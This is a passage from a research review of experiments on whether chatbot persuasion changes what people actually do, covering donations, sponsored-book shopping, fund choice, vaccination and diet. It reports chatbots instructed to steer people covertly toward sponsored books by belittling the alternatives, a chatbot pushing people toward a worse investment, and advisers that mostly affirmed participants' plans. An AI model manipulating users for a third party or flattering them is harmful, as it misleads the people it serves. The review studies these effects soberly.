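None of the differences was statistically significant. The interval for ChatGPT's effect compared with no advice, calculated from the published test, runs from about £10 less to £1 more, which is good evidence that the chat did not raise giving by much. But participants rated the AI's advice as 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice. Ratings of how convincing a chatbot is are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do after talking with it.

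The transcripts suggest why so little happened. By one measure, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the participant was doing or planning, compared with 47% of the human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. When it advised participants, it suggested an average of under £37, almost the same as the human advisers. It seems to have adapted its advice to the participant instead of arguing for the choice it made on its own.

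The lottery prize was also much larger than the £1 bonus in the Save the Children experiment, and it was hypothetical for everyone but the winner. The lack of an instruction to persuade is therefore only one possible reason for the different result. The shopping experiment tested the effect of such an instruction directly.

### Choosing a sponsored book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 American eBook readers picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, then varied how the shop presented them.

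| How people shopped | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

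Random picking would give 20%. Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot made no detectable difference, while instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34.4 percentage points, so the large effect came from the instruction and not from the chat format.

The evidence that labels don't protect people is less certain. The researchers recruited the last two groups in the table about two weeks after the first three, so the labelled and unlabelled persuasion groups weren't randomised at the same time. The fall of 5.7 percentage points also has an interval of about −12.5 to 1.1, calculated from the published standard errors, so the labels may have done nothing or may have prevented a fair number of sponsored choices.

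Much of the chatbots' persuasion consisted of making the other books sound dull, either by adding caveats to their descriptions or by describing them in a few flat words. Customers chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the chatbots did more of this. The chatbots chose when to use these techniques, so some of this relationship may reflect the kind of customer they were talking to.

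People chose a free book rather than buying one, and only 30% to 39% kept it when the researchers offered $1 instead, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. That share did not differ significantly between the five groups, so the chatbot changed which book people picked without detectably changing how often they preferred it to $1. If about 35% of people in each group kept their book, whether or not it was sponsored, about 21 in every 100 people who used the persuasive chatbot would have kept a sponsored book, compared with 8 in every 100 who used the search engine.

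After the researchers revealed the purpose of the study and named the sponsored books, they repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had met a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again. (The team later found that it couldn't deliver the books and paid their price in cash, but participants didn't know this when they chose.)

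The effects look different on a working shopping site, where customers spend their own money. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments that a large international retail platform ran in 2023 and 2024. The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought, which raised sales by 16.3% compared with offering no live help. More customers bought something, but the average purchase was about the same size.

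That 16.3% is a relative increase, unlike the percentage-point effects in the book experiment. If 2 in 100 customers would have bought without the chatbot, a 16.3% rise would make it about 2.3. The retail chatbot acted more like a shop assistant than a campaigner, and Fang and colleagues can't separate the sales it gained by answering questions from those it gained by persuasion, though returns and customer ratings did not get worse. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two were consultants to it.

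### Choosing a worse investment

People who choose a sponsored book may like it just as much as the one they would otherwise have picked. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice with a right answer. Participants first decided how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while fund B took 6 units and 3%. For a payment of $x$, the funds therefore returned amounts proportional to

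$$A: (x-2)\times 0.91 \qquad B: (x-6)\times 0.97$$

Fund B is better for a payment of 100, giving 91.2 against A's 89.2, but A is better for a payment of 30, giving 25.5 against B's 23.3. The index multiplies both amounts by the same number, so for a given payment the better fund stays better whatever the market does, and economists call the other fund "dominated".

The chatbot, GPT-5 mini, had access to the fees and the amount invested. Greubel and colleagues told it to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. In another version, participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. Human advisers earned a commission if the participant chose the fund the adviser had to promote.

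| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the participant's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Person working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The researchers ran the groups one after another, so comparisons within a row are the most reliable. Changing only which fund the chatbot promoted changed the share of correct choices by 52.8 percentage points, compared with 31.3 points for lay advisers. The professionals' effect was closer to the chatbot's, but only 200 participants received their advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about the size of that gap.

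These effects are among the largest in any of the experiments, even though the conversations were very brief and participants most often sent just one message. The subject probably explains much of this. Few people have a settled opinion about two fictitious funds, and working out the answer takes some arithmetic, so accepting advice is reasonable. It was less reasonable once people knew that the bank had an interest in their choice, but knowing this made no detectable difference. However, participants didn't know which fund earned the bank its bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to adjust for the bias.

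Among participants who had invested enough for fund B to be better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted fund A. Many of those who chose B without advice may have been following a rule of thumb, picking the fund with the lower percentage fee, and people like them could easily be argued out of that rule if they couldn't justify it.

### How much was at stake

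The percentages in the investment experiment make the mistake sound expensive, but the real sums were tiny. The index grew by an average of 18% per period, and 400 units were worth £1. Someone who invested all 100 units each time and chose the wrong fund would lose, on average,

$$(91.18 - 89.18) \times \left(1.18 + 1.18^2 + \dots + 1.18^6\right) \approx 22 \text{ units} \approx 6\text{p}$$

A saver who stood to lose thousands of pounds over thirty years might check the fees, ask someone else or wait a day.

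The other acts also required people to give up little. Participants could give Save the Children at most £1, from a bonus they had only just heard about. AppcoUK's past campaigns for the same charity raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. The people choosing books paid nothing for them, and most preferred a dollar. Signing means giving up some privacy and probably getting some unwanted email. Only the retail platform's customers were spending their own money, and they had come to the site to shop.

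Participants also made their choices right after the conversation, in the same paid session, while the arguments were fresh. They didn't have to remember the cause the next day or look for a way to support it. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, put the petition form one click away from the chat.

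## Do conversations about vaccines lead to vaccinations?

Getting a child vaccinated takes more effort than signing an online petition. A parent has to find a clinic, make an appointment and bring the child, and may have to pay. The two most informative trials of chatbots for encouraging vaccination used LLMs to discuss the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancers. Their results seem to conflict. In one, parents' intentions to vaccinate rose but reported vaccinations did not. In the other, more parents booked or got the vaccine for their child, although the share who said they were willing did not detectably change.

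### Higher intentions, but no more reported vaccinations

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, recruited 1,297 parents online in the United States, Canada and the UK, each with a child aged 11 to 17 who had not had the vaccine or whose vaccination status was unknown. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading material from their own country's health agency. The other two talked for three minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination. It replied in its default style to one group and in short, informal messages to the other.

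Before the trial, parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within 12 months at 27 out of 100 on average. All three treatments raised that figure immediately.

| Treatment | Immediate effect against no message (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Official materials | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 |

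The materials' effect was 13.5 points on the 100-point scale, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), a news summary of the study. By the same conversion, the default chatbot's effect was about 12 points and the conversational one's about 8. After 45 days, parents who had read the materials still scored 5.9 points higher than those who had seen no message, but neither chatbot had a detectable effect. No treatment raised the share of parents who reported a vaccination at 15 or 45 days.

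In the UK political experiments, a static message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, but here it did at least as well as a conversation. The health agencies' texts ran to about 600 words, three times as long as the political messages, and parents couldn't move on for three minutes. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), Sehgal doubts that every hesitant parent would choose to spend that long on a government web page. In an earlier trial by Xu and colleagues, a GPT-4 chatbot beat an official brochure by about 4 points, but parents had to spend only one minute reading the brochure, while they chatted for an average of twelve minutes.

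The difference between the two chatbots' effects fits the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by giving information. The default version wrote 821 words per conversation on average, while the conversational version, which had a weaker effect, wrote 373.

It is less certain that the materials' effect outlasted the default chatbot's. The preprint, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025), covers only 930 parents but gives more detail. At 45 days the materials led the default chatbot by 3.5 points, with an interval from about −2 to 9, so the difference could be chance. At day 15, neither chatbot had a detectable effect in the preprint, but in the published version the conversational chatbot was still slightly ahead of no message, by 0.11 standard deviations. When effects are this close to zero, adding a few hundred parents can easily change which ones are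 significant.

Sehgal and colleagues also tested an easier action by showing American parents a link for booking a vaccination at a pharmacy straight after the treatment. Almost none clicked on it, and the treatments made no clear difference. The petition chatbots had substantially increased signing with a link that was just as easy to reach. But those chatbots were instructed to get signatures, and clicking the pharmacy link was a step towards a vaccination that many of these parents did not want.

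### More bookings without more willingness

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, ran a cluster randomised trial in ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province in early 2024, assigning 180 whole classes at random. They analysed 2,671 parents of girls who had neither had the HPV vaccine nor booked it. Parents in half the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks and got a reminder with the link every four days. The chatbot took its answers from a database that public health experts had checked and that included where to get the vaccine and how to book. The other parents got only the usual local promotion.

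| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot group (1,294) | Usual care (1,377) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated or booked | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |
| – vaccinated | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| – booked | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Parent consulted a health professional about it | 635 (49.1%) | 242 (17.6%) |
| Parent willing to vaccinate (share before the trial) | 70.9% (74.3%) | 68.1% (72.1%) |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Hou and colleagues estimate that parents in the chatbot group were 3.85 times as likely to vaccinate or book a vaccination (interval 2.48 to 5.97). Willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. The researchers counted every parent who had vaccinated or booked as strongly willing, which should, if anything, have made the chatbot group look more willing.

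The two results are compatible because there were far more willing parents than bookings. In the chatbot group, 961 parents were willing at the start and 92 had booked or vaccinated by the end. The chatbot could therefore have produced all the extra bookings without changing anyone's mind, much as the petition chatbots got signatures from people who already supported the cause. Some parents may have changed their minds too, since the interval for willingness includes a relative rise of up to about 7%.

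The main result consists mostly of bookings rather than vaccinations. Hou and colleagues checked vaccinations against official records, but relied on parents' reports for bookings because there was no unified appointment system. Parents preferred a vaccine that protects against nine types of HPV, and the wait for it was often half a year or longer, so the two-week trial was too short to show how many of the 75 bookings led to a vaccination. For vaccinations alone, the chatbot group was ahead by 1.2 percentage points, a difference based on 18 girls.

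It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the conversations. Hou and colleagues could match 1,051 parents in the chatbot group to a conversation, and 69 of them (6.6%) booked or vaccinated. Of the 243 parents they could not match, 23 (9.5%) did so, compared with 1.8% of the usual-care group. Some of the unmatched parents may have used the chatbot under different details, or another family member may have used it. If most of the unmatched parents never used it, then probably either the reminders account for much of the effect or parents in the chatbot group were more willing to report a booking. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the reminders alone may have increased interest.

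The figure for consultations may also be inflated. The chatbot could answer as a "nurse" or a "vaccine expert", and some parents may have counted those conversations when asked whether they had consulted a health professional.

Parents who chose the nurse booked or vaccinated more often than those who talked only with the expert (9.6% against 5.2%). Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that simpler, warmer language helps. But parents chose which one to talk to, and those already close to booking may have preferred the nurse. Sehgal and colleagues assigned the chatbot's style at random, and the more informal version did worse on intentions to vaccinate.

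### Why nationality doesn't explain the difference

The trials of Chinese and Western parents also differed in almost every other way, so we can't conclude from them that chatbots get Chinese parents to act but not Western ones.

| | Sehgal and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | Average stated chance of vaccinating: 27 out of 100 | About 73% willing to vaccinate |
| Recruitment | Paid online panels | Class teachers; 3,304 of 3,894 parents joined |
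| Use of the chatbot | One required conversation of at least 3 minutes | Optional for two weeks, with reminders; median session 2.9 minutes |
| Comparison | No message, or official materials | Usual local promotion |
| Access and price | Routine vaccine, usually free or insured | Family pays $48 to $183 a dose; preferred vaccine scarce |
| Outcome | Vaccination reported by the parent at 15 and 45 days | Vaccination in official records, or a reported booking, within two weeks |

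The parents' starting views are probably the most important difference, and they depend heavily on each country's vaccination programme. About 60% of American adolescents have had the HPV vaccine, so a trial of unvaccinated children recruits from the families who remain after years of routine offers, many of whom have presumably already said no. In the Chinese schools, fewer than 7% of the girls had been vaccinated or had a booking, so nearly every family was eligible, including many that liked the idea but had never arranged it. An American trial soon after the vaccine's introduction might have recruited many such parents.

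Chinese parents had access to the chatbot for two weeks, but the typical parent logged in once, and three-quarters of users spent no more than about nine minutes with it in total. Length of use therefore explains less of the difference from a three-minute chat than two weeks of access would suggest. It may matter more that parents could open the chatbot when they had a question, and that reminders repeatedly brought the subject to their attention.

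The University of Pennsylvania researchers who ran the Western trial criticise the Chinese one for comparing the chatbot with no intervention. According to Penn Engineering, they point out that ordinary health materials might have worked just as well. This is a good objection to any claim that parents needed a chatbot, but it doesn't explain why the two trials got different results, because Sehgal and colleagues' chatbots didn't detectably raise vaccination even when the comparison group saw nothing.

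The Pennsylvania team also suggests that a lack of time, money or access to a doctor may have kept intentions from turning into vaccinations. Those barriers alone would lead us to expect a worse result from the Chinese chatbot, because parents there faced a high price and a shortage. But those parents only had to make a booking, which they could do before either problem was solved.

In the preprint, Sehgal and colleagues propose that part of the contrast could be due to trust in AI, which is more than twice as high in China according to surveys. This is plausible, but neither trial varied trust. Separating nationality from the other differences would require running the same trial in both places. A planned trial would fill another gap by testing whether a chatbot adds anything to ordinary information. Its registry entry, *Effectiveness of Large Language Model-Based Chatbot Among Female University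 Students* (2025), describes randomly assigning parents and students to a chatbot, educational videos, both or neither, and measuring vaccination.

### How many people a trial needs to detect extra vaccinations

The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because the Western trial was too small to detect a modest rise in vaccination. A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

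$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares with the outcome in the two groups. The bottom of the fraction matters most, because halving the difference makes the required sample about four times as large.

How large a difference should we have expected in the Western trial? Suppose parents' stated chances were perfectly accurate and the vaccinations were spread evenly over the year. The default chatbot's 12-point effect on intentions would then produce, by day 45,

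$$12 \times \frac{45}{365} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

of extra vaccinations, even if the effect on intentions never faded. The regression results in the preprint imply that roughly 9% of all the parents reported a vaccination by then, so 9% is a reasonable starting rate for the calculation.

| Change to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| Intention rises by 0.33 SD (the conversational chatbot's effect) | 145 |
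| Vaccinated or booked: 1.8% to 7.1% (the Chinese result) | 235 |
| Vaccinated only: 0.07% to 1.3% (the Chinese result) | 700 |
| Reported vaccination: 9% to 14.3% | 570 |
| Reported vaccination: 9% to 10.5% | 6,100 |

Sehgal and colleagues had about 324 parents per group before anyone dropped out. That was more than enough to detect the changes in intention, but they would have needed almost twenty times as many to reliably detect the increase in vaccinations that those changes implied. Their finding that no intervention increased vaccination is therefore only weak evidence that the changes in intention didn't lead to vaccinations.

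The fourth row applies the Chinese increase of 5.3 percentage points to Western parents. The Western trial had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect that large. In the preprint, the default chatbot's estimated effect on reported vaccination at day 15 was 3 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 7, so the data are consistent with an increase like the Chinese one. They do rule out a nearly fourfold increase in vaccinations, which is how much the Chinese chatbot increased bookings and vaccinations combined. An increase of that size would have raised vaccination from 9% to about 35% of parents, and even a small trial would have detected it.

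The Chinese trial needed more people than the table shows because it randomised classes. Parents in the same class share a school and talk to each other, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty unrelated parents. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of parents per class and $\rho$ measures how similar they are. Hou and colleagues had assumed a $\rho$ of 0.05, but it turned out to be 0.113. With about 15 parents per class, the multiplier is 2.6, so the trial needed around 600 parents per group to detect its main result. It had about 1,300. For vaccinations alone it would have needed about 1,800, so the 1.2-point difference is imprecise. A rough interval that allows for the classes runs from 0.2 to 2.3 points.

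Large trials with long follow-ups are hard to run. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) describes a plan to test an animated conversational character by randomising 875 parent-adolescent pairs and measuring HPV vaccination over 16 months. The paper reports 21 randomised pairs.

### Scripted chatbots in Hong Kong

The largest increase in vaccinations came from a scripted chatbot, not an LLM. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied 610 adults from India, Pakistan and Nepal who lived in Hong Kong. The chatbot worked in English, Urdu and Nepali, and sent messages and reminders twice a week for four weeks. These included the steps for booking an appointment, and people could ask to talk with a trained research assistant. The control group got their community centre's usual services,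 with no messages about vaccines.

| Vaccinated, according to vaccination records | Chatbot group (306) | Control group (304) |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, after the programme | 177 (57.8%) | 4 (1.3%) |
| Influenza, three months later | 208 (68.0%) | 6 (2.0%) |
| COVID-19, after the programme | 6 (2.0%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| COVID-19, three months later | 7 (2.3%) | 2 (0.7%) |

Wong and colleagues randomised only six community centres, three to each group, so a local event at one centre could have had a large influence. Even if every chatbot centre did better than every control centre, a complete separation in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of the 20 possible ways to divide the centres, or 10% of the time. The reported p-values below 0.01 therefore depend on the statistical model as well as on the randomisation. The rate in the control group was also surprisingly low, since the researchers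 had expected about 15%. The effect on influenza vaccination is too large to dismiss, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

The comparison between the two vaccines is more informative because the people, the city and the chatbot were the same. Right after the programme, intentions to get each vaccine had risen more in the chatbot group than in the control group, but only influenza vaccinations rose much. By 2023 Hong Kong had lifted its COVID-19 restrictions, and official guidance recommended another booster only for priority groups. A similar rise in stated intention can therefore lead to many vaccinations or almost none in the same population, which is another reason not to explain the HPV results by nationality.

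In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested another chatbot on 177 Hong Kong adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. An algorithm structured the chatbot's dialogues and software analysed what people typed, but the researchers don't describe it as an LLM. The chatbot used motivational interviewing alongside five weekly lessons, while the control group got weekly links to government websites.

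Hesitancy, the main outcome, did not differ significantly between the groups. Readiness to be vaccinated, on a 0–10 scale, was 1.4 points higher in the chatbot group just after the programme, but only 0.2 points higher six months later. I wouldn't put much weight on the first difference, because it was barely significant (p = 0.048) and Li and colleagues report removing the "30% top outliers" before the analysis. They did not treat vaccination as an outcome, and about four in five participants had already had three doses.

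In interviews afterwards, some participants said they would consider another dose only if the virus got worse or the government required it. One wanted the program to help elderly users contact the hospital and make appointments instead of just giving them information.

Other trials suggest that a chatbot can increase vaccination by making it easier. Wong and colleagues cite an Argentine trial with 249,705 participants, in which a WhatsApp chatbot that simplified getting vaccinated more than tripled COVID-19 vaccinations at a time of low demand. The chatbot's designers had not tried to reduce hesitancy.

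Answering people's questions may help too. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* describes a trial with 374 Hong Kong residents aged 65 or over, who could get the vaccine free. Some used a chatbot that combined scripted, tailored messages with AI answers to their questions, and others used a standard chatbot programme that couldn't answer questions. More people in the first group got vaccinated. The same chatbot provided both the tailoring and the answers, so the trial can't show which made the difference.

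## Why can a changed belief or intention leave behaviour unchanged?

After reading official materials or talking with a chatbot, parents in the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues became more likely to say they would vaccinate, but no more of them reported doing it. Psychologists were studying gaps like this long before chatbots existed. Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, set out an influential account of how intentions form and when people act on them. In this theory, an intention depends on three things:

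- the person's attitude towards the act itself
- the subjective norm, meaning the social pressure they feel to do it or not
- perceived behavioural control, meaning how easy or hard they expect it to be

Whether people act on an intention depends partly on how much control they actually have over the behaviour. They may lack the time, money, skills or cooperation from others that it requires. For example, a chatbot can make a parent keener on a vaccine, but the parent may still live too far from a clinic to get it.

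Ajzen adds that a measure of intention has to match the act it is used to predict. To predict who will give to the Red Cross, researchers should ask about giving to the Red Cross, not about giving in general. Many chatbot experiments measure something less specific, such as agreement with a policy, so their results would predict any particular act rather poorly even if people always did what they intended.

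### How much does behaviour change when intentions do?

People who intend to exercise do exercise more, but that doesn't show that changing someone's intention would change what they do. To test whether it would, Webb and Sheeran (2006, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*) collected 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had changed intentions. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Conner and Norman (2025, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*) review this meta-analysis and several similar ones.

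| Experiments | Change in attitude or intention (SD) | Change in behaviour (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 47 that changed intentions, various behaviours | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 25 that changed intentions about exercise or healthy eating | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 11 that changed intentions about physical activity | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 87 that changed attitudes, various behaviours | 0.47 | 0.38 |

So behaviour usually does change, but by less. The first row suggests that a change in intention produces a change in behaviour about 55% as large (0.36 ÷ 0.66). That may be too low, because the meta-analysis included only experiments with a significant effect on intentions, and selecting for success tends to exaggerate the 0.66. But it may also be too high, because some treatments change behaviour without changing intentions. Webb and Sheeran found 15 more experiments with almost no effect on intentions (0.07), and behaviour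 in those still changed by 0.20. Comparing the two sets gives a more cautious figure:

$$\frac{0.36 - 0.20}{0.66 - 0.07} \approx 0.27$$

If a chatbot raised intentions by 0.5 SD, we would expect behaviour to change by between 0.14 and 0.27 SD. This estimate is rough because the two sets of experiments probably differed in other ways. A trial would need about 63 people per group to detect the change in intention reliably, but between 210 and 850 per group to detect the change in behaviour. Like the HPV trial, a study designed around intentions can therefore be too small to detect the usual change in behaviour.

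### Six explanations and how to tell them apart

When the gap is real, it can have several causes, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The act costs too much | Making it cheaper or easier increases action more among persuaded people than in the control group |
| The chance comes later, and people forget | People still intend to act when asked again, and a plain reminder is enough |
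| The attitude fades | By the time of the choice, persuaded people answer like the control group |
| Habit takes over | People keep the intention but follow it only for things they do rarely, or when something disrupts their routine |
| Other people constrain the choice | People change what they do alone, but not what they do with family or in public |
| The answer never reflected a firm view | The effect is missing from the start if a seemingly unrelated survey asks the question, or if the answer costs money |

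Researchers can narrow the possible explanations considerably by asking people about their intentions again when they have the chance to act. If the intention has gone, it either faded or was never firm. If it remains, the obstacle is more likely to be the money or effort required, forgetting, habit or other people.

Earlier research gives most of these explanations some support. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, stable intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60, compared with 0.27 for unstable ones. Webb and Sheeran found that changes in intention had larger effects on behaviour when people had more control over the act, when researchers followed up within about 11 weeks, and when the situation didn't favour habit. The effects were also typically larger on objective measures of behaviour than on self-reports. We would expect the opposite if people mainly exaggerated to please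 the researchers.

Signing a petition straight after a chat avoids nearly all of these obstacles, because the form is one click away and there is no habit to break. Diet is much harder to change. In the experiments on attitudes, Conner and Norman report smaller effects on frequent behaviours, such as diet, than on occasional ones, such as cancer screening. The effects were also smaller when the aim was to reduce a behaviour.

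### Eating less meat

*Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025) surveyed 101 people before and after a brief conversation with ChatGPT-4o about meat. Afterwards, people were less committed to eating meat and believed less strongly that it is necessary and natural. Their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not detectably weaken. The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice.

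The chat didn't detectably change people's beliefs that eating meat is "nice" and "normal", and these may be the beliefs that matter most for what people eat. Conner and Norman distinguish judgements about whether an act is useful or healthy from judgements about whether it is pleasant. In a meta-analysis that included both, only the judgements about pleasantness predicted changes in behaviour. The belief that eating meat is "nice" is a judgement about pleasantness, and the belief that it is "normal" is close to Ajzen's subjective norm. The chat may therefore have weakened people's justifications for eating meat more than their motives. But Karakaş and Jaeger didn't measure what anyone ate, and with 101 people they could have missed a small change in the "nice" and "normal" beliefs.

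The best evidence on what people eat after a persuasive message comes from a study of a documentary rather than a chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) tested a 20-minute film about how animal products affect health, the environment and animal welfare. In one experiment with 300 Americans, 68% of those who had just seen it said they would cut down over the next week, compared with 20% of those who had watched an unrelated talk.

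In another experiment, the team randomised 649 people and contacted them again 12 days later with what looked like a separate food survey. Those who had seen the documentary reported eating only about 9 grams less meat and animal products per week than the control group, with an interval from about 170 grams less to 155 grams more.

The film's effect on intentions was 0.65 SD. Behaviour usually changes 55% as much as intentions do, so diet should have changed by about 0.35 SD, but the interval for diet excludes any reduction larger than 0.17 SD. Even a more cautious ratio of 27% would predict a change of 0.18 SD. People therefore changed their diets less than research on other behaviours would lead us to expect.

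A secondary analysis suggested that attentive viewers ate about 250 grams less, which is hard to reconcile with the main result. About three-quarters of viewers passed the attention check, so a reduction that large among them should have lowered the group's average by far more than 9 grams.

It's less clear why so little changed. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, 2015) describes four groups of people, defined by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Mathur and colleagues couldn't sort viewers into these groups because they hadn't recorded what people ate before the film, so they couldn't tell who had cut down. However, the 12-day survey also showed no clear effect on how much people cared about health, the environment or animal welfare. If habit had been the only obstacle, viewers should still have cared more than the control group did. The result fits better with attitudes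 that faded or were never firm, although the survey did not measure intentions.

Mathur and colleagues tried to detect answers meant to please. Right after the film, they asked people what they had eaten in the previous week, which the film could not have changed. Viewers reported eating about 115 grams less than the control group, but the interval ran from about 330 grams less to 100 more, so the check was inconclusive.

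A third experiment added pledges, planning exercises and a reminder email, and 60% of viewers pledged to reduce or give up at least one food. These additions should have helped if people had mainly been forgetting their intentions. Reported consumption was about 70 grams a week lower than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only a third of participants came back, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

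Other attempts to reduce meat eating haven't clearly done better. In *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab summarises a meta-analysis of the most rigorous trials and concludes that no persuasive message has been reliably shown to reduce overall consumption of meat and animal products. Consumption of red and processed meat appears easier to reduce, but people may eat more chicken and fish instead.

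Unlike a film, a chatbot could suggest meals that a particular person would enjoy. But no published chatbot trial seems to have observed what people chose to eat afterwards. In *Changing Hearts and Plates*, researchers gave students either an animal-advocacy pamphlet or an unrelated one, then tracked more than 200,000 food purchases in the college's dining halls. The same method, with a chatbot conversation in place of the pamphlet, would show whether students' choices changed without relying on their memory or honesty.

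### Simulated people are easier to persuade

Researchers sometimes test persuasive messages on simulated participants, which are language models instructed to answer as people with particular backgrounds. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared 1,129 real Americans with simulated versions of the same people and with 1,200 invented characters. Each participant either read a persuasive statement about climate change and plastic or had a five-round chat, and each statement or chat used one of four persuasion strategies.

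On a 0–100 scale, real people's intentions to act more sustainably rose by about 1 point, compared with 11 for simulated versions of them and 19 for the invented characters. Among real people alone, neither kind of chat clearly did better than the written statement on most outcomes. The few statistically significant results were small, and there were about as many as chance would produce in so many tests.

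Participants' intentions barely changed, so this was not a case of people forming an intention and then failing to act on it. The study also didn't measure later behaviour. In a single session, participants reported how much single-use plastic they used, stated their intentions and chose between products. In the preprint's abstract, Doudkin and colleagues warn about predicting "real-world behavior". They changed this to the more accurate "human responses" in the published version, *From Synthetic to Human* (2025).

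The answers about past plastic use show how unrealistic the simulations were. Five rounds of chat can't change how much plastic someone has already used, and real people's answers hardly changed. But the simulated people's answers changed by about 21 points on a 100-point scale, and the invented characters' by about 17. Doudkin and colleagues suspect that the simulations were biased towards socially desirable answers. Mathur and colleagues had looked for the same kind of bias in real people by asking them about the previous week's meals.

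Errors like these can affect which messages researchers test. Doudkin and colleagues chose their four strategies after trying a longer list on 15,000 simulated participants, and scientific information was among those they dropped. In the large UK experiments with real people, an instruction to use facts and evidence changed attitudes the most. The simulations may therefore have led the team to discard their most promising option. The same caution applies to *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025), because simulated conversations can suggest what to try but can't show whether anyone would eat less meat.

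### A seven-week nutrition trial

In *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025), 81 participants logged their meals in an app for seven weeks. All of them had a scripted chatbot that summarised their food diary. For one group, Llama 3 8B, a small language model, reworded the chatbot's messages. Another group had the reworded messages and also a version of the model trained to offer nutritional counselling.

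Neither addition brought people consistently closer to their dietary goals. The average distance from the calorie target fell from 26.7% to 23.4% with counselling and from 22.0% to 21.3% with the scripted chatbot alone, but the difference between these falls could easily be due to chance. Only one of the 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients was significant, about as many as chance would produce.

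However, the trial was far too small to rule out a useful effect. With about 27 people per group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{15.7}{27}} \approx 0.76 \text{ SD}$$

That is about twice the average effect on behaviour in Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis, which was 0.36 SD. If counselling had produced an effect of that average size, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Using several weeks of data for each person helps somewhat, but not enough to make the trial conclusive.

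Li and colleagues were also testing whether these particular features improved a scripted chatbot, not whether a chatbot is better than nothing. Everyone kept a food diary and received reminders, which may have affected their diets. The counselling was fairly generic and didn't use the person's own diary, and they acknowledge that a larger model might have done better. They didn't measure whether the counselling changed anyone's intentions, so the trial can't show whether people weren't persuaded or were persuaded but didn't change what they ate.

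### Conspiracy beliefs and social media posts

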